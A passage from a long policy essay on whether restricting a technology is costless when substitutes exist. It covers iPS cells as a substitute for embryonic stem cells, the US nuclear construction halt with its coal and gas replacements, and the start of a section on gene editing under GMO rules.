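- removing a single cell from an early embryo, as fertility clinics do for genetic tests, and leaving the rest to grow
- engineering something that would yield stem cells but lacked the ability to develop as an embryo
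- turning an ordinary body cell back into a pluripotent one

The council found the last of these the least morally troubling, but nobody knew how to do it. Scientists were already trying some of the others. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the third in mice by disabling a gene that an embryo needs to form a placenta. In 2006 an American company derived human stem cell lines from single embryo cells, although the embryos in that experiment did not survive.

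In July 2006 the Senate voted 100 to 0 for a bill to fund the search for alternatives, even though senators disagreed about research on embryos. On the same day, it passed the first of the bills that Bush vetoed. The House failed to pass the bill on alternatives.

### Four genes

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes. A skin cell differs from an embryonic stem cell mainly in which genes are active. Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, at Kyoto University, thought a skin cell might become pluripotent again if they switched on the right genes.

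Yamanaka and Takahashi chose 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells and used viruses to carry extra copies into mouse skin cells. They had engineered the skin cells to survive a drug only if a gene typical of embryonic stem cells became active. With all 24 genes, a few colonies survived. They then left out one gene at a time to learn which ones mattered, and eventually needed only four: Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. These genes make proteins that turn other genes on and off. After the added genes have been active for some weeks, the cell's own genes take over and keep it pluripotent.

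Yamanaka's group published the mouse result in 2006 and repeated it with human cells in 2007. Thomson's laboratory reported a similar result with human cells at the same time, using a partly different set of four genes. Yamanaka called the products *induced pluripotent stem cells*, or iPS cells. The first versions were too risky for patients, because the viruses used to deliver the genes left them in the cell's DNA, and one of those genes, c-Myc, can cause cancer. Later methods avoid leaving the genes behind.

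The funding limit probably did little to bring about Yamanaka's discovery. He worked in Japan, where American grant rules did not apply to him. DuPont dropped its CFC research when regulation looked unlikely, but nothing similar links American stem cell policy to the discovery in Kyoto. Yamanaka did have a moral motive. He recalled looking at an embryo through a microscope, thinking of his daughters and concluding that "we can't keep destroying embryos for our research" (New York Times, quoted in Louttit 2026, *Public Comment*). The discovery also depended on the field it was supposed to replace. Yamanaka picked his 24 genes from research on embryonic stem cells, mostly from mice, and checking whether the human version had worked required human embryonic cells for comparison.

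### Why the argument went quiet

Thomson called the new cells "the beginning of the end of the controversy", and the news coverage did fade. In 2015 a team that included the biologist Konrad Hochedlinger published what looked like the final evidence that the new cells were equivalent to embryonic stem cells. Earlier studies had found differences between the two types, but they had usually compared cells from different people. Hochedlinger's team turned embryonic stem cells into skin-like cells and reprogrammed those, so both types had the same DNA. The team found no consistent difference in gene activity, and both types were equally good at becoming nerve cells. BioEdge's *Is the great stem cell debate over?* noted that a report in the journal Science about the study had attracted no comments.

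But by then President Barack Obama had lifted Bush's limit on federal funding. He did so in March 2009, sixteen months after the announcement of human iPS cells, and this removed most of what the scientists had complained about. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment stayed, so federal grants still could not pay for deriving a line, but they could pay for research on new lines derived with other money.

Both sides' later actions suggest that the substitute had satisfied neither of them. On the opponents' side, two researchers who worked on adult stem cells, a Christian medical association and an agency that arranges embryo adoptions sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, blocked funding for research on embryonic stem cells. An appeals court suspended the order a month later and overturned it in April 2011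 by two votes to one, and the case was over by early 2013. Meanwhile, scientists kept deriving embryonic stem cell lines. NIH (2026) reports in a notice about its stem cell policy that it has approved 503 lines under the 2009 rules, the last of them in December 2023. It is hard to see why anyone would have kept doing this work if iPS cells had made embryonic ones unnecessary in 2007.

The 2009 policy therefore better explains why the fight quieted in the following years, at least on the scientists' side. iPS cells may have mattered more later, as scientists lost interest in new embryonic lines.

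### What scientists did with the new cells

Scott and colleagues tested directly whether iPS cells were replacing embryonic ones. They analysed 2,086 papers and recorded which cells the more recent papers used. The table gives their results for the first and last years they compared. The embryonic-only row is calculated by subtraction.

| Cells used in the paper | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Embryonic only | about 279 (95%) | 413 (72%) |
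| Both | 3 (1%) | 100 (17%) |
| iPS only | 12 (4%) | 61 (11%) |

Scientists took up iPS cells far faster than they had taken up embryonic ones. Yet in 2010 embryonic cells still appeared in 89 per cent of the papers, and most of the growth in iPS research came from papers that used both. Among senior authors who published on iPS cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 used both types and only 14 used iPS cells alone.

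The survey helps explain this. Researchers used embryonic lines as the standard for judging iPS lines, and one researcher described H9, an embryonic line, as "needed for a positive control". Scott and colleagues concluded that the two technologies were complements, and that cutting funds for embryonic research would badly damage iPS research too.

Their data support the second conclusion better than the first. Anyone testing a possible replacement has to use the old and new versions side by side for a while, so these papers could equally have come from the early stage of a substitution, as Scott and colleagues acknowledge. But the figures do show that a government that stopped funding embryonic research in 2010 could not have expected iPS research to continue unharmed.

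### Which cells reach patients

By the 2020s the balance had moved towards iPS cells, though less completely than early enthusiasts had suggested. Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023), in *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, counted 109 clinical studies up to the end of 2022. Roughly half used embryonic cells, but most new studies since 2018 had used iPS cells. reNEW's *Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide* (2025) reports a later review that counted 116 approved trials and more than 1,200 patients treated by December 2024. *Structure Variations and 3D Genome Disruption* puts the iPS share of these trials at about 60 per cent. The registry that Kobold and colleagues used had grown to 182 studies by October 2025, according to Mah, one of its staff.

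*Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species* reports that in February 2026 Japan conditionally approved two treatments made from iPS cells, one for heart failure and one for Parkinson's disease. These were the first approvals for either type of cell, but embryonic cells are not far behind. Of five Parkinson's trials listed in *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*, three use embryonic cells and two use iPS cells. Products made from embryonic cells have also reached phase III, usually the last stage before approval, for Parkinson's, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy.

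Companies have practical reasons to keep using embryonic cells. The great promise of iPS cells was that doctors could make them from the patient's own body, so the immune system would not reject them. But only 10 of the 109 studies used the patient's own cells, partly because making a separate batch for each patient is expensive. Kobold and colleagues see no advantage in iPS cells when one batch has to serve many patients. Embryonic cells need no reprogramming, and their licences are simpler to arrange.

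What a new project loses by giving up embryonic cells, B − b, may now be close to zero. A company in the middle of a phase III trial would lose much more, because it would probably have to start testing again with a different product. Makers of asthma inhalers had the same difficulty when they gave up CFCs.

### Opposite conclusions from the same cells

If scientists can get pluripotent cells from skin, few will fight for federal money to get them from embryos. One conclusion is that the restriction is moot and there is no reason to repeal or extend it.

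Opponents of embryo research concluded that if scientists no longer need embryonic cells, the government should stop funding research on them, including research it has funded for decades. *Time to End Embryo-Destroying Stem Cell Research*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, bases this argument on the 2015 study. It points out that President Clinton's bioethics commission endorsed funding in 1999 only on the condition that no less troubling alternative existed, and said the question should be revisited as science advanced. The institute argues that by 2015 that condition no longer held.

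This is a fair point against anyone who accepted the commission's reasoning. A substitute makes the existing rule less burdensome, but it does the same for every stricter rule. People who want a stricter rule then have a reason to exaggerate how good the substitute is, and people who still use the restricted technology have a reason to dwell on the substitute's faults. The 2015 study supported the institute's position less than the institute suggested. Hochedlinger said that iPS cells could not yet replace embryonic ones in every situation, and that embryonic cells were still "an important reference point".

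### The dispute returns in 2026

For more than ten years the argument for ending the research had little effect on policy. That changed after Jay Bhattacharya became director of NIH in 2025. At his confirmation hearing, he said in a discussion of vaccines developed with fetal cell lines that the products of science should be "ethically acceptable to everybody". In September 2025, *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?*, a post on a stem cell blog, warned that embryonic stem cell research might be next to lose funding after fetal tissue research. In January 2026 Bhattacharya ended NIH support for research on human fetal tissue, citing alternatives and declining use.

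On 23 January NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public where other methods could replace them. Scientists with NIH grants may still use the 503 approved lines. The formal notice cautiously describes iPS and adult stem cells as complementing embryonic ones or replacing them "in some instances". In it, NIH also asks which research would be impossible without embryonic cells, and reports that its spending on them has been roughly level since 2019 while spending on iPS cells has grown. The press release that NIH (2026) issued the same day is less cautious, quoting Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, on moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete".

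Many of the replies restated positions from twenty years earlier. Grassley (2026) and 22 other members of Congress, including Wicker, for whom the Dickey-Wicker Amendment is partly named, urged NIH to close its registry of lines and end all funding for embryonic stem cell research. They put that funding at more than $1.2 billion between 2021 and 2024, and argued that the research had produced no approved treatment in the United States, while ethical alternatives had helped millions of patients.

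That comparison is misleading because the millions of patients received adult stem cells, mostly in bone marrow transplants, and those cells cannot substitute for pluripotent ones. iPS cells also failed the letter's own test, since they had no approved treatment in the United States either.

The ISSCR replied that iPS cells "do not replace" embryonic ones, because scientists still use embryonic cells as the benchmark, and that losing them would endanger current trials. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) reports that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, also asked NIH to lift the pause. The benchmark argument is a good reason to keep the existing lines but a weaker one for deriving more. In the 2010 survey, two-thirds of the embryonic-cell researchers who discussed why a line was useful named H1, H7 or H9, all of which date from 1998. Researchers can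 keep using H9 without destroying another embryo. Bush's compromise relied on similar reasoning, but neither side is asking for that compromise now.

Committed opponents' position never depended on how good the substitute was. Louttit, who directs life sciences at the Charlotte Lozier Institute, says that a good scientific reason for using embryonic cells would not be enough to justify it. A substitute is more likely to change the minds of people who dislike destroying embryos but would accept it for a cure. Comments closed on 24 April 2026, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since.

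### Embryos made from stem cells

Pluripotent cells have meanwhile reopened the question in another form, because under the right conditions they can organise themselves into something resembling an embryo.

Scientists who study real embryos have long worked under a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. An American ethics board proposed it in 1979, a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed it in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. At about 14 days, before the nervous system begins to form, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks out the axis of the future body. After that an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. For decades the limit did not hold scientists back, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a dish. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

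The main organs begin to form in the weeks after day 14, and some pregnancies fail then, but scientists have very little material from this period. Embryo models offer a way to study it. In 2020 scientists in Britain and the Netherlands grew clumps of human stem cells with some features of a three-week embryo, though without a brain or the tissues that become the placenta. In 2021 two teams made "blastoids", which resemble the five-day blastocyst, and one team made theirs from reprogrammed skin cells. In 2023 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used embryonic stem cells to grow a much more complete model, similar to an embryo at day 14. Because no egg was fertilised, it is unclear when such a model's 14 days should start.

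The ISSCR has changed its advice twice in response to embryo models made from stem cells. Its 2021 guidelines required full ethical review of models that included an embryo's supporting tissues, but asked scientists only to report simpler ones. They also removed growing real embryos past 14 days from the list of forbidden research. As the models improved, the distinction between complete and incomplete ones became hard to apply, and the ISSCR dropped it in 2025. Under the new guidelines, all three-dimensional models need some form of oversight, a scientific justification and a planned end point. Nobody may put one in a womb or grow it to the point where it might survive.

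National regulators have disagreed. Australia's regulator decided that the blastoids made from skin cells are legally embryos, so scientists need a licence to make them and must observe the 14-day limit. In Britain, where the models appear to fall outside the law on embryos, a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists published a voluntary code in 2024. It sets no single time limit and has a committee consider each project. In the United States, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment covers organisms derived by "any other means" from human diploid cells, which include skin cells, so a sufficiently complete model could lose federal funding even if it was made from iPS cells. In 2023, the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days.

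People who object to ending a life that could have become a child can call embryo models a substitute, as long as the models couldn't become children. But anyone who thinks a developing human body deserves protection however it began will call them a workaround, because they let scientists obey the 14-day rule while growing the kind of thing the rule was meant to protect.

Better science won't necessarily settle this, because a model is useful to the extent that it behaves like an embryo, and the closer it comes, the stronger the case for treating it as one. BPS, which replaced BPA in receipts, had a similar problem. In 2023 scientists in China transferred blastoids made from monkey cells into eight female monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, which soon ended. Doing the same with a human model would be the most direct way to find out what it can become, but the ISSCR's guidelines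 and the British code both forbid it.

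## Was the halt in US nuclear construction really costless?

American electricity companies that gave up on nuclear reactors in the 1970s already had an alternative in coal, while refrigerator makers and stem cell scientists had to wait for someone to develop one. Coal plants and reactors both boil water and use the steam to turn a generator, and customers can't tell which one their electricity comes from.

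The halt in reactor building cost power companies and their customers little, at least for most of the period, which helps explain why it lasted. AI Impacts' estimate that nuclear power would cost about the same as gas even under gentler regulation supports this. But coal smoke makes people ill, and neither the companies nor their customers had to pay for that harm.

### The orders dry up

Congress never banned new reactors. The halt came about because companies stopped ordering them and cancelled many that they had already ordered.

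In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete nuclear plants at a fixed price, expecting to lose money on them and make it back on later sales. Pope reports in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that utilities ordered 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Orders peaked again in 1973, when President Nixon predicted that reactors would generate half of the country's electricity by 2000.

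Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, according to the American Physical Society. In the second half of 1974, they postponed about half of their nuclear projects. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a report from the time that attributed the
postponements to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand. Federal regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974 but only two in 1979, the last of the century. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, no reactor construction started between 1977 and 2013.

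The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted, happened on 28 March 1979, too late to explain why orders collapsed. It did more damage to plants that companies were already building. Patel (2018) reports in *THE BIG PICTURE* that by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 per cent of the capacity they had ordered, and that the scrapped projects had already cost about $10 billion. Cancellations continued after that. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 259 reactors ordered since 1953 and 124 cancelled.

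The halt was hard to notice for a long time because 47 reactors that regulators had approved before 1977 were still coming into service. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, the nuclear share of American electricity rose from 1.4 per cent in 1970 to 12.5 per cent in 1978. It was above 20 per cent in the late 1990s.

### Why companies stopped

Electricity sales grew by 7.5 per cent a year between 1963 and 1973, enough to double them in under ten years. Utilities planned their reactors assuming this growth would continue, but it averaged 2.6 per cent a year over the next twenty years. In the Pacific Northwest, a 1968 plan called for 20 large new plants by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on more than $2 billion of bonds.

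Slower growth in demand does not fully explain the halt, since 2.6 per cent a year for twenty years still means about two-thirds more electricity. Utilities had to generate that extra electricity, and they had reasons to avoid using reactors.

The main reason for the halt was cost. In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company expected to build its Shoreham plant for $75 million. It later enlarged the design, and the plant eventually cost $6 billion. Inflation and high interest rates were partly responsible for rising costs across the industry. Utilities also kept ordering bigger reactors, often started construction before engineers had finished the design, and never settled on a standard model. The American Physical Society points out that utilities ordered virtually all of the reactors that ever ran within about eight years, which left little time to learn from the early ones.

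Regulation and cost are hard to separate. A new safety rule could force a company to rebuild part of an unfinished plant while still paying interest on the whole plant. Utilities complained bitterly about this, though according to Pope most studies have found that safety and security concerns largely justified the cost of the rules. The Zimmer plant in Ohio offers support for both views. Its owners gave up on it in 1984, when it was 97 per cent complete, because satisfying the regulators would have taken two more years and another $1.5 billion. But a private investigator had earlier revealed that the regulators' regional office had never inspected defective welds in the plant's safety systems.

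Opponents of nuclear power organised huge demonstrations, including one at Seabrook in New Hampshire in 1977, although polls suggest they never had majority support among Americans. They had most effect where they could delay or block a licence. The Shoreham plant was finished in 1984 but never sold any electricity, because county officials decided they could not evacuate the area safely after an accident.

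The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) listed all of these causes, along with operating problems. It also noted that some utilities had built reactors at an acceptable cost, so the troubles were not all inherent in the technology. Demand and finance probably best explain the collapse of 1974, because utilities cited them when they deferred projects. Regulation and opposition do more to explain why so many half-built plants were abandoned in the 1980s and why nobody ordered replacements.

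Only the part of the halt that regulation and opposition caused counts as a restriction. Many of the orders would have disappeared anyway, so it is wrong to blame the restriction for all the coal utilities burned afterwards.

### Coal, then gas

Coal was the first substitute for new reactors. Its suppliers had already cut their prices by shipping it in trains that carried nothing else, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. When Wisconsin regulators rejected a proposed reactor at Tyrone, they told the company to study a coal plant instead. The owners of the nearly finished Zimmer reactor converted it into a coal plant.

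Gas came later, partly because of another restriction. In the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978, Congress limited the use of gas in new power plants, and it lifted most of those limits in 1987. That year a Michigan utility began converting its abandoned Midland reactors, which were 85 per cent complete, into a gas plant. Engineers had meanwhile improved the combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine similar to a jet engine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Companies could build these plants quickly and with little capital.

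Between 1992 and 2005, US power companies built about 270,000 megawatts of gas plants, and only 14,000 megawatts of coal and nuclear plants combined. (A large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts.) Coal and nuclear power still supplied almost 70 per cent of American electricity in that period. Nuclear power accounted for about a fifth, so coal must have supplied roughly half.

Deregulation also favoured gas. Regulated utilities had been able to pass the cost of a reactor on to their customers, however high it turned out to be. In states that deregulated electricity, shareholders had to bear any overrun, so they preferred plants that were cheap to build, even if the fuel might become expensive.

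In the early 2000s, so many new power plants were burning natural gas that its price quadrupled, and some large industrial users moved abroad. The price rise was a fairly good test of whether cheap alternatives to nuclear power had been keeping the halt in place. In 2002 the Department of Energy started a programme to revive reactor building, and in 2005 Congress offered new reactors a tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Several groups of companies prepared licence applications.

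Then drilling companies learned to extract gas cheaply from shale, the price fell, and only two of the projects reached construction, with two reactors each. The owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Georgia Power finished its two reactors at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024, about fifty years after it had cancelled two earlier ones at the same site. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, thinks companies in deregulated states won't regain confidence in building reactors until gas costs about $8 per million British thermal units.

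Interest in ending the halt therefore rose and fell with the price of the alternative, which supports the view that coal and gas kept most utilities from fighting the halt. By 2024 gas supplied 42 per cent of American electricity, nuclear power 18 per cent and coal 16 per cent.

### A cost that was not on the bill

People who used electricity usually lost little from the halt (B − b was small), because coal power was as useful as nuclear power and often no more expensive. The harm of the alternative, h, fell on people living downwind of coal plants, whether or not they bought any of the electricity.

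The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, ran both nuclear and coal plants. In 1985 it shut down its two nuclear stations, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, under pressure from regulators who had become much stricter since Three Mile Island. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, examined what happened near TVA's coal plants in the eighteen months before and after the shutdown. Coal appears to have replaced the lost electricity unit for unit. The Paradise plant supplied about a quarter of the replacement power.

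In the county around Paradise, airborne particle concentrations rose from between 40 and 50 micrograms per cubic metre to between 50 and 60, still well below the legal limit of 75. Babies born there after the shutdown weighed about 134 grams less than expected from births near coal plants whose output hardly changed. The average before the shutdown was about 3,270 grams. The loss was larger for babies exposed for more of the pregnancy. The effect disappeared when Severnini repeated the analysis with a false shutdown date in 1979.

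TVA's residential customers paid the same rates in 1985 as in the two years before, so they would not have learned from their bills that anything had changed.

The birth-weight result is weaker evidence than the switch to coal. It comes from one county, and babies did not get lighter around the Cumberland plant, where coal output also rose a good deal and particles increased by a similar amount. Severnini suggests that particles do harm only above about 50 micrograms, a level that Cumberland's county did not reach, but something else may have lowered birth weights near Paradise. The effect is also suspiciously large, at roughly 110 grams for each extra 10 micrograms of particles. The review of earlier research that Severnini cites implies between 17.5 and 42 grams.

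The study also does not put a value on the risk that the shutdown removed. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and a contractor concluded that operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. A regulator who left those stations running to protect babies near Paradise would have accepted a real risk of a nuclear accident.

Coal plants also brought some benefit where electricity was scarce. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Clay, Lewis and Severnini found that new coal capacity in the mid-twentieth century raised infant mortality in counties where most people already had electricity, but not in counties where few did. By the 1980s nearly all American homes had electricity, so that benefit had mostly gone.

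The halt probably continued to harm people's health even after utilities stopped needing new plants. In 2024, American reactors generated 816 billion kilowatt-hours and coal plants 721 billion, so a second nuclear fleet of the same size could have replaced all the remaining coal. But utilities did not pay for the harm caused by coal smoke, so they had no financial reason to build a reactor just to close a working coal plant.

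### Germany's early closures

Germany provides better data, because it shut about half of its nuclear capacity within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) describes how he and two other economists estimated the consequences. They trained a machine-learning model on German data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared its predictions with and without the closed reactors.

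Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences of Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, gives such a comparison for 2017. Lignite is a soft, brown kind of coal.

| Germany in 2017 | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (terawatt-hours) | 86.2 | 139.4 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 |
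| Wholesale price per megawatt-hour | $47.30 | $45.50 |
| Deaths a year from power plants | about 8,550 | about 7,410 |

Coal replaced about two-thirds of the lost nuclear output. The wholesale electricity price rose by only 4 per cent, while deaths rose by about 15 per cent. Hard coal caused about 32 deaths per terawatt-hour, lignite 26 and gas 9. Replacing a reactor with gas is therefore much less harmful than replacing it with coal, and gas releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide when it burns. But a reactor emits neither smoke nor carbon dioxide, so gas is still worse than nuclear power on these measures.

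*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from the higher risk of death from air pollution. The journal version, published under the same title (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Even the lower figure is a serious cost, but such a large revision shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, including the value placed on each life.

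One possible objection is that the row for renewables is the same in both columns. If closing reactors encouraged Germans to build more wind and solar power, the model overstates how much coal power the phase-out added, because it omits the coal power that the extra wind and solar displaced. Deschenes says that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost output when he and his colleagues allowed for faster investment in renewables.

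The harder objection is about accidents. The economists argue that policymakers would think the closures worthwhile only if they significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident, but Deschenes concedes that the benefits are difficult to measure. There have been very few large reactor accidents, so data on past ones can't show that people are wrong to fear one much worse than Fukushima. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out.

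### Cold homes and hot summers in Japan

Japan got about 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors before the Fukushima accident and none fourteen months after it. Utilities restarted old fossil-fuel plants and imported more fuel, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 per cent in four years. Replacing the nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 per cent of GDP.

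Unlike TVA's customers, Japanese households faced higher electricity prices when reactors shut down. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions that had depended heavily on reactors with those that had not. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no reactors. A 10 per cent price rise reduced household use by about 3 per cent, and the reduction was clearer in winter. Most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating, so some became colder.

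Neidell and colleagues then compared cold-weather deaths in 21 large cities when electricity was cheaper with those when it was more expensive. They attribute 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, or more than 4,500 if the result is extended to all of Japan. By comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from Fukushima's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

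The comparison with Fukushima depends on the national figure, because the deaths calculated for the 21 cities are slightly fewer than the deaths from radiation and evacuation together. That figure is based on the assumption that people elsewhere face similar weather and react to prices in the same way. More importantly, closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident, not the one that had already happened, and the study does not estimate how likely another accident was.

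In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) calculate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. The government had also set electricity-saving targets of up to 15 per cent in summer and urged people to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. Comparing regions with stricter and looser targets, He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, mostly in hot weather.

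Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, which compared deaths before and after the earthquake. In the 15 prefectures that reduced their electricity use most, heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices in hot weather. Higher electricity prices probably killed some people in winter, but the evidence doesn't establish whether the summer campaigns cost lives.

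All these studies are about closing working reactors rather than deciding not to build new ones. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so closing it wastes most of the money spent on it, which a company saves if it never builds the reactor. The American halt was therefore less wasteful than Germany's or Japan's closures, though each unit of coal power used in place of nuclear power did the same kind of harm.

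Models suggest that the harms would still be uneven if the United States closed its remaining reactors. Jacoby and Paltsev find that carbon dioxide emissions would increase, while electricity prices would probably rise and GDP fall by relatively small amounts. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* simulates a year without nuclear power, in which power plants burn more coal, gas and oil and emit more of the pollutants that form smog and fine particles.

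### Countries with worse alternatives

France had little fuel of its own when oil prices rose sharply in 1973, and the following year its government committed to building reactors on a large scale. By the mid-1980s reactors supplied about half of France's electricity, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*, and the share later passed 70 per cent. Giving up reactors would have meant paying for imported fuel indefinitely, whereas American utilities could buy domestic coal.

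Japan, which also imports most of its fuel, gave up its reactors for a time and then began to bring them back, restarting the first in August 2015. Doing without them was expensive, but the restarts were slow because each station had to meet new safety standards. *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* reports that nearly seven years after the accident, five reactors were running and 28 were still closed.

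Germany could be stricter about nuclear power as long as it had its own lignite and could import hard coal and gas. In early 2022 it was buying 55 per cent of its gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, relying on imported fuel looked much worse. South Korea suspended its nuclear phase-out over concerns about energy security. But the German government reaffirmed its plan and, after a short delay, closed the last three reactors in April 2023.

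Alternatives don't decide everything, since voters may accept a halt even when a bad alternative makes it expensive. Opposition to nuclear power in Germany goes back to the 1970s and helped to found the Green party, and many Germans remember Chernobyl. Italy also depends heavily on imported energy, yet its voters effectively ended nuclear power there in 1987. France had other advantages too, since one state-owned utility could build the same design repeatedly, and the French government wanted nuclear weapons.

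### Power shortages and new plans

American utilities and their customers are now challenging the halt again. Technology companies need a lot of electricity for their data centres, and several have agreed to buy nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which will reopen to supply it. In January 2026 Meta signed a 20-year contract for 2,176 megawatts from two stations in Ohio. Most such deals either keep existing reactors running or help finance designs that have not yet run commercially.

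The federal government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. In June 2026 the Department of Energy offered up to $17.5 billion in conditional loans to help buy the parts that take longest to make. Small test reactors have advanced faster, and five built under a federal programme had sustained a chain reaction by August.

Gas is still the easier choice. In February 2026 the Department of Energy agreed to a $26.5 billion loan package, the largest in its history, with subsidiaries of the Southern Company, which built the Vogtle reactors. The money will help pay for 5,300 megawatts of new gas plants and for upgrades that add 345 megawatts to existing reactors.

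## Did gene editing get crops around the rules on genetic modification?

The rules on genetically modified crops covered some methods of changing a plant's DNA and left out others, so a seed developer could sometimes switch methods, sell a plant with the same trait, and skip years of review. A utility that gave up on reactors had no similar option and had to burn coal or gas instead. Whether a plant made by an exempt method is a substitute or a workaround depends on what people feared from modified crops.

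### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

Breeders have been causing mutations on purpose for about a century. They expose seeds to radiation or DNA-damaging chemicals, which cause random changes throughout the genome. They then grow the survivors and keep any plant with a useful new trait, along with whatever other mutations it carries. Breeders have produced more than 3,000 crop varieties this way.

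Since the 1980s, scientists have also been able to insert a gene from an unrelated species, which makes the plant *transgenic*. The usual carrier is *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Scientists replace the tumour-causing genes with the gene they want. They can also coat tiny metal particles with DNA and fire them into plant cells with a "gene gun".

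Gene editing changes the DNA that a plant already has. In CRISPR, a short piece of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell repairs the cut but often loses or adds a few nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, which can disable a gene. If scientists supply a template, the cell may copy in a specific change instead. Scientists often use the bacterium *Agrobacterium* to insert the genes for the CRISPR machinery into the plant's DNA, because it is a convenient way to deliver them. Breeders can then select offspring that inherited the edit but not those genes, so the final plant contains no foreign DNA.

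### What brings a plant under the rules

In the European Union, whether a crop falls under the rules on genetic modification depends on the method used to make it. A 2001 directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Plants bred with radiation or chemicals meet that definition, but the directive exempts them because breeders had used those methods for decades without apparent harm.

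The United States never passed a law specifically on genetically modified crops. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had powers over *plant pests*, organisms that injure plants or make them ill, and in 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) extended those powers to genetic engineering. It regulated an engineered plant if a pest had supplied some of the DNA or delivered it. *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that engineers used both as a source of DNA and to deliver it, is a plant pest, and so are the viruses from which they took other useful sequences. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* explains that the rule therefore covered the plants engineers most commonly made at the time. Developers needed permission for field trials, and could sell the crop freely only after a petition with extensive data on plant-pest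 risk.

Writers often call the European system *process-based* and the American one *product-based*, as *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops* does. The second label is too generous to the old American rule, under which the same gene could bring a plant under regulation or not, depending on the tool that delivered it. A product-based rule would depend on what the plant does, such as whether it survives being sprayed with weedkiller. Developers noticed that the plant-pest test was a specification-based limit, which named a measurable feature of the plant in place of the harm.

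### A lawn grass with no plant pests in it

Under the ordinary procedure, Scotts Miracle-Gro, an American lawn-care company, had needed APHIS's permission for field trials of a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that survived the weedkiller glyphosate, because the grass contained plant-pest DNA. The grass escaped from trials in Oregon in 2003, and in 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty.

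Scotts also wanted a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass for lawns, and this time made it without using plant pests. It used a gene gun in place of *Agrobacterium* and took the new DNA from thale cress, rice and maize. In September 2010 the company wrote to USDA that the bluegrass therefore fell outside the regulations. The department agreed on 1 July 2011.

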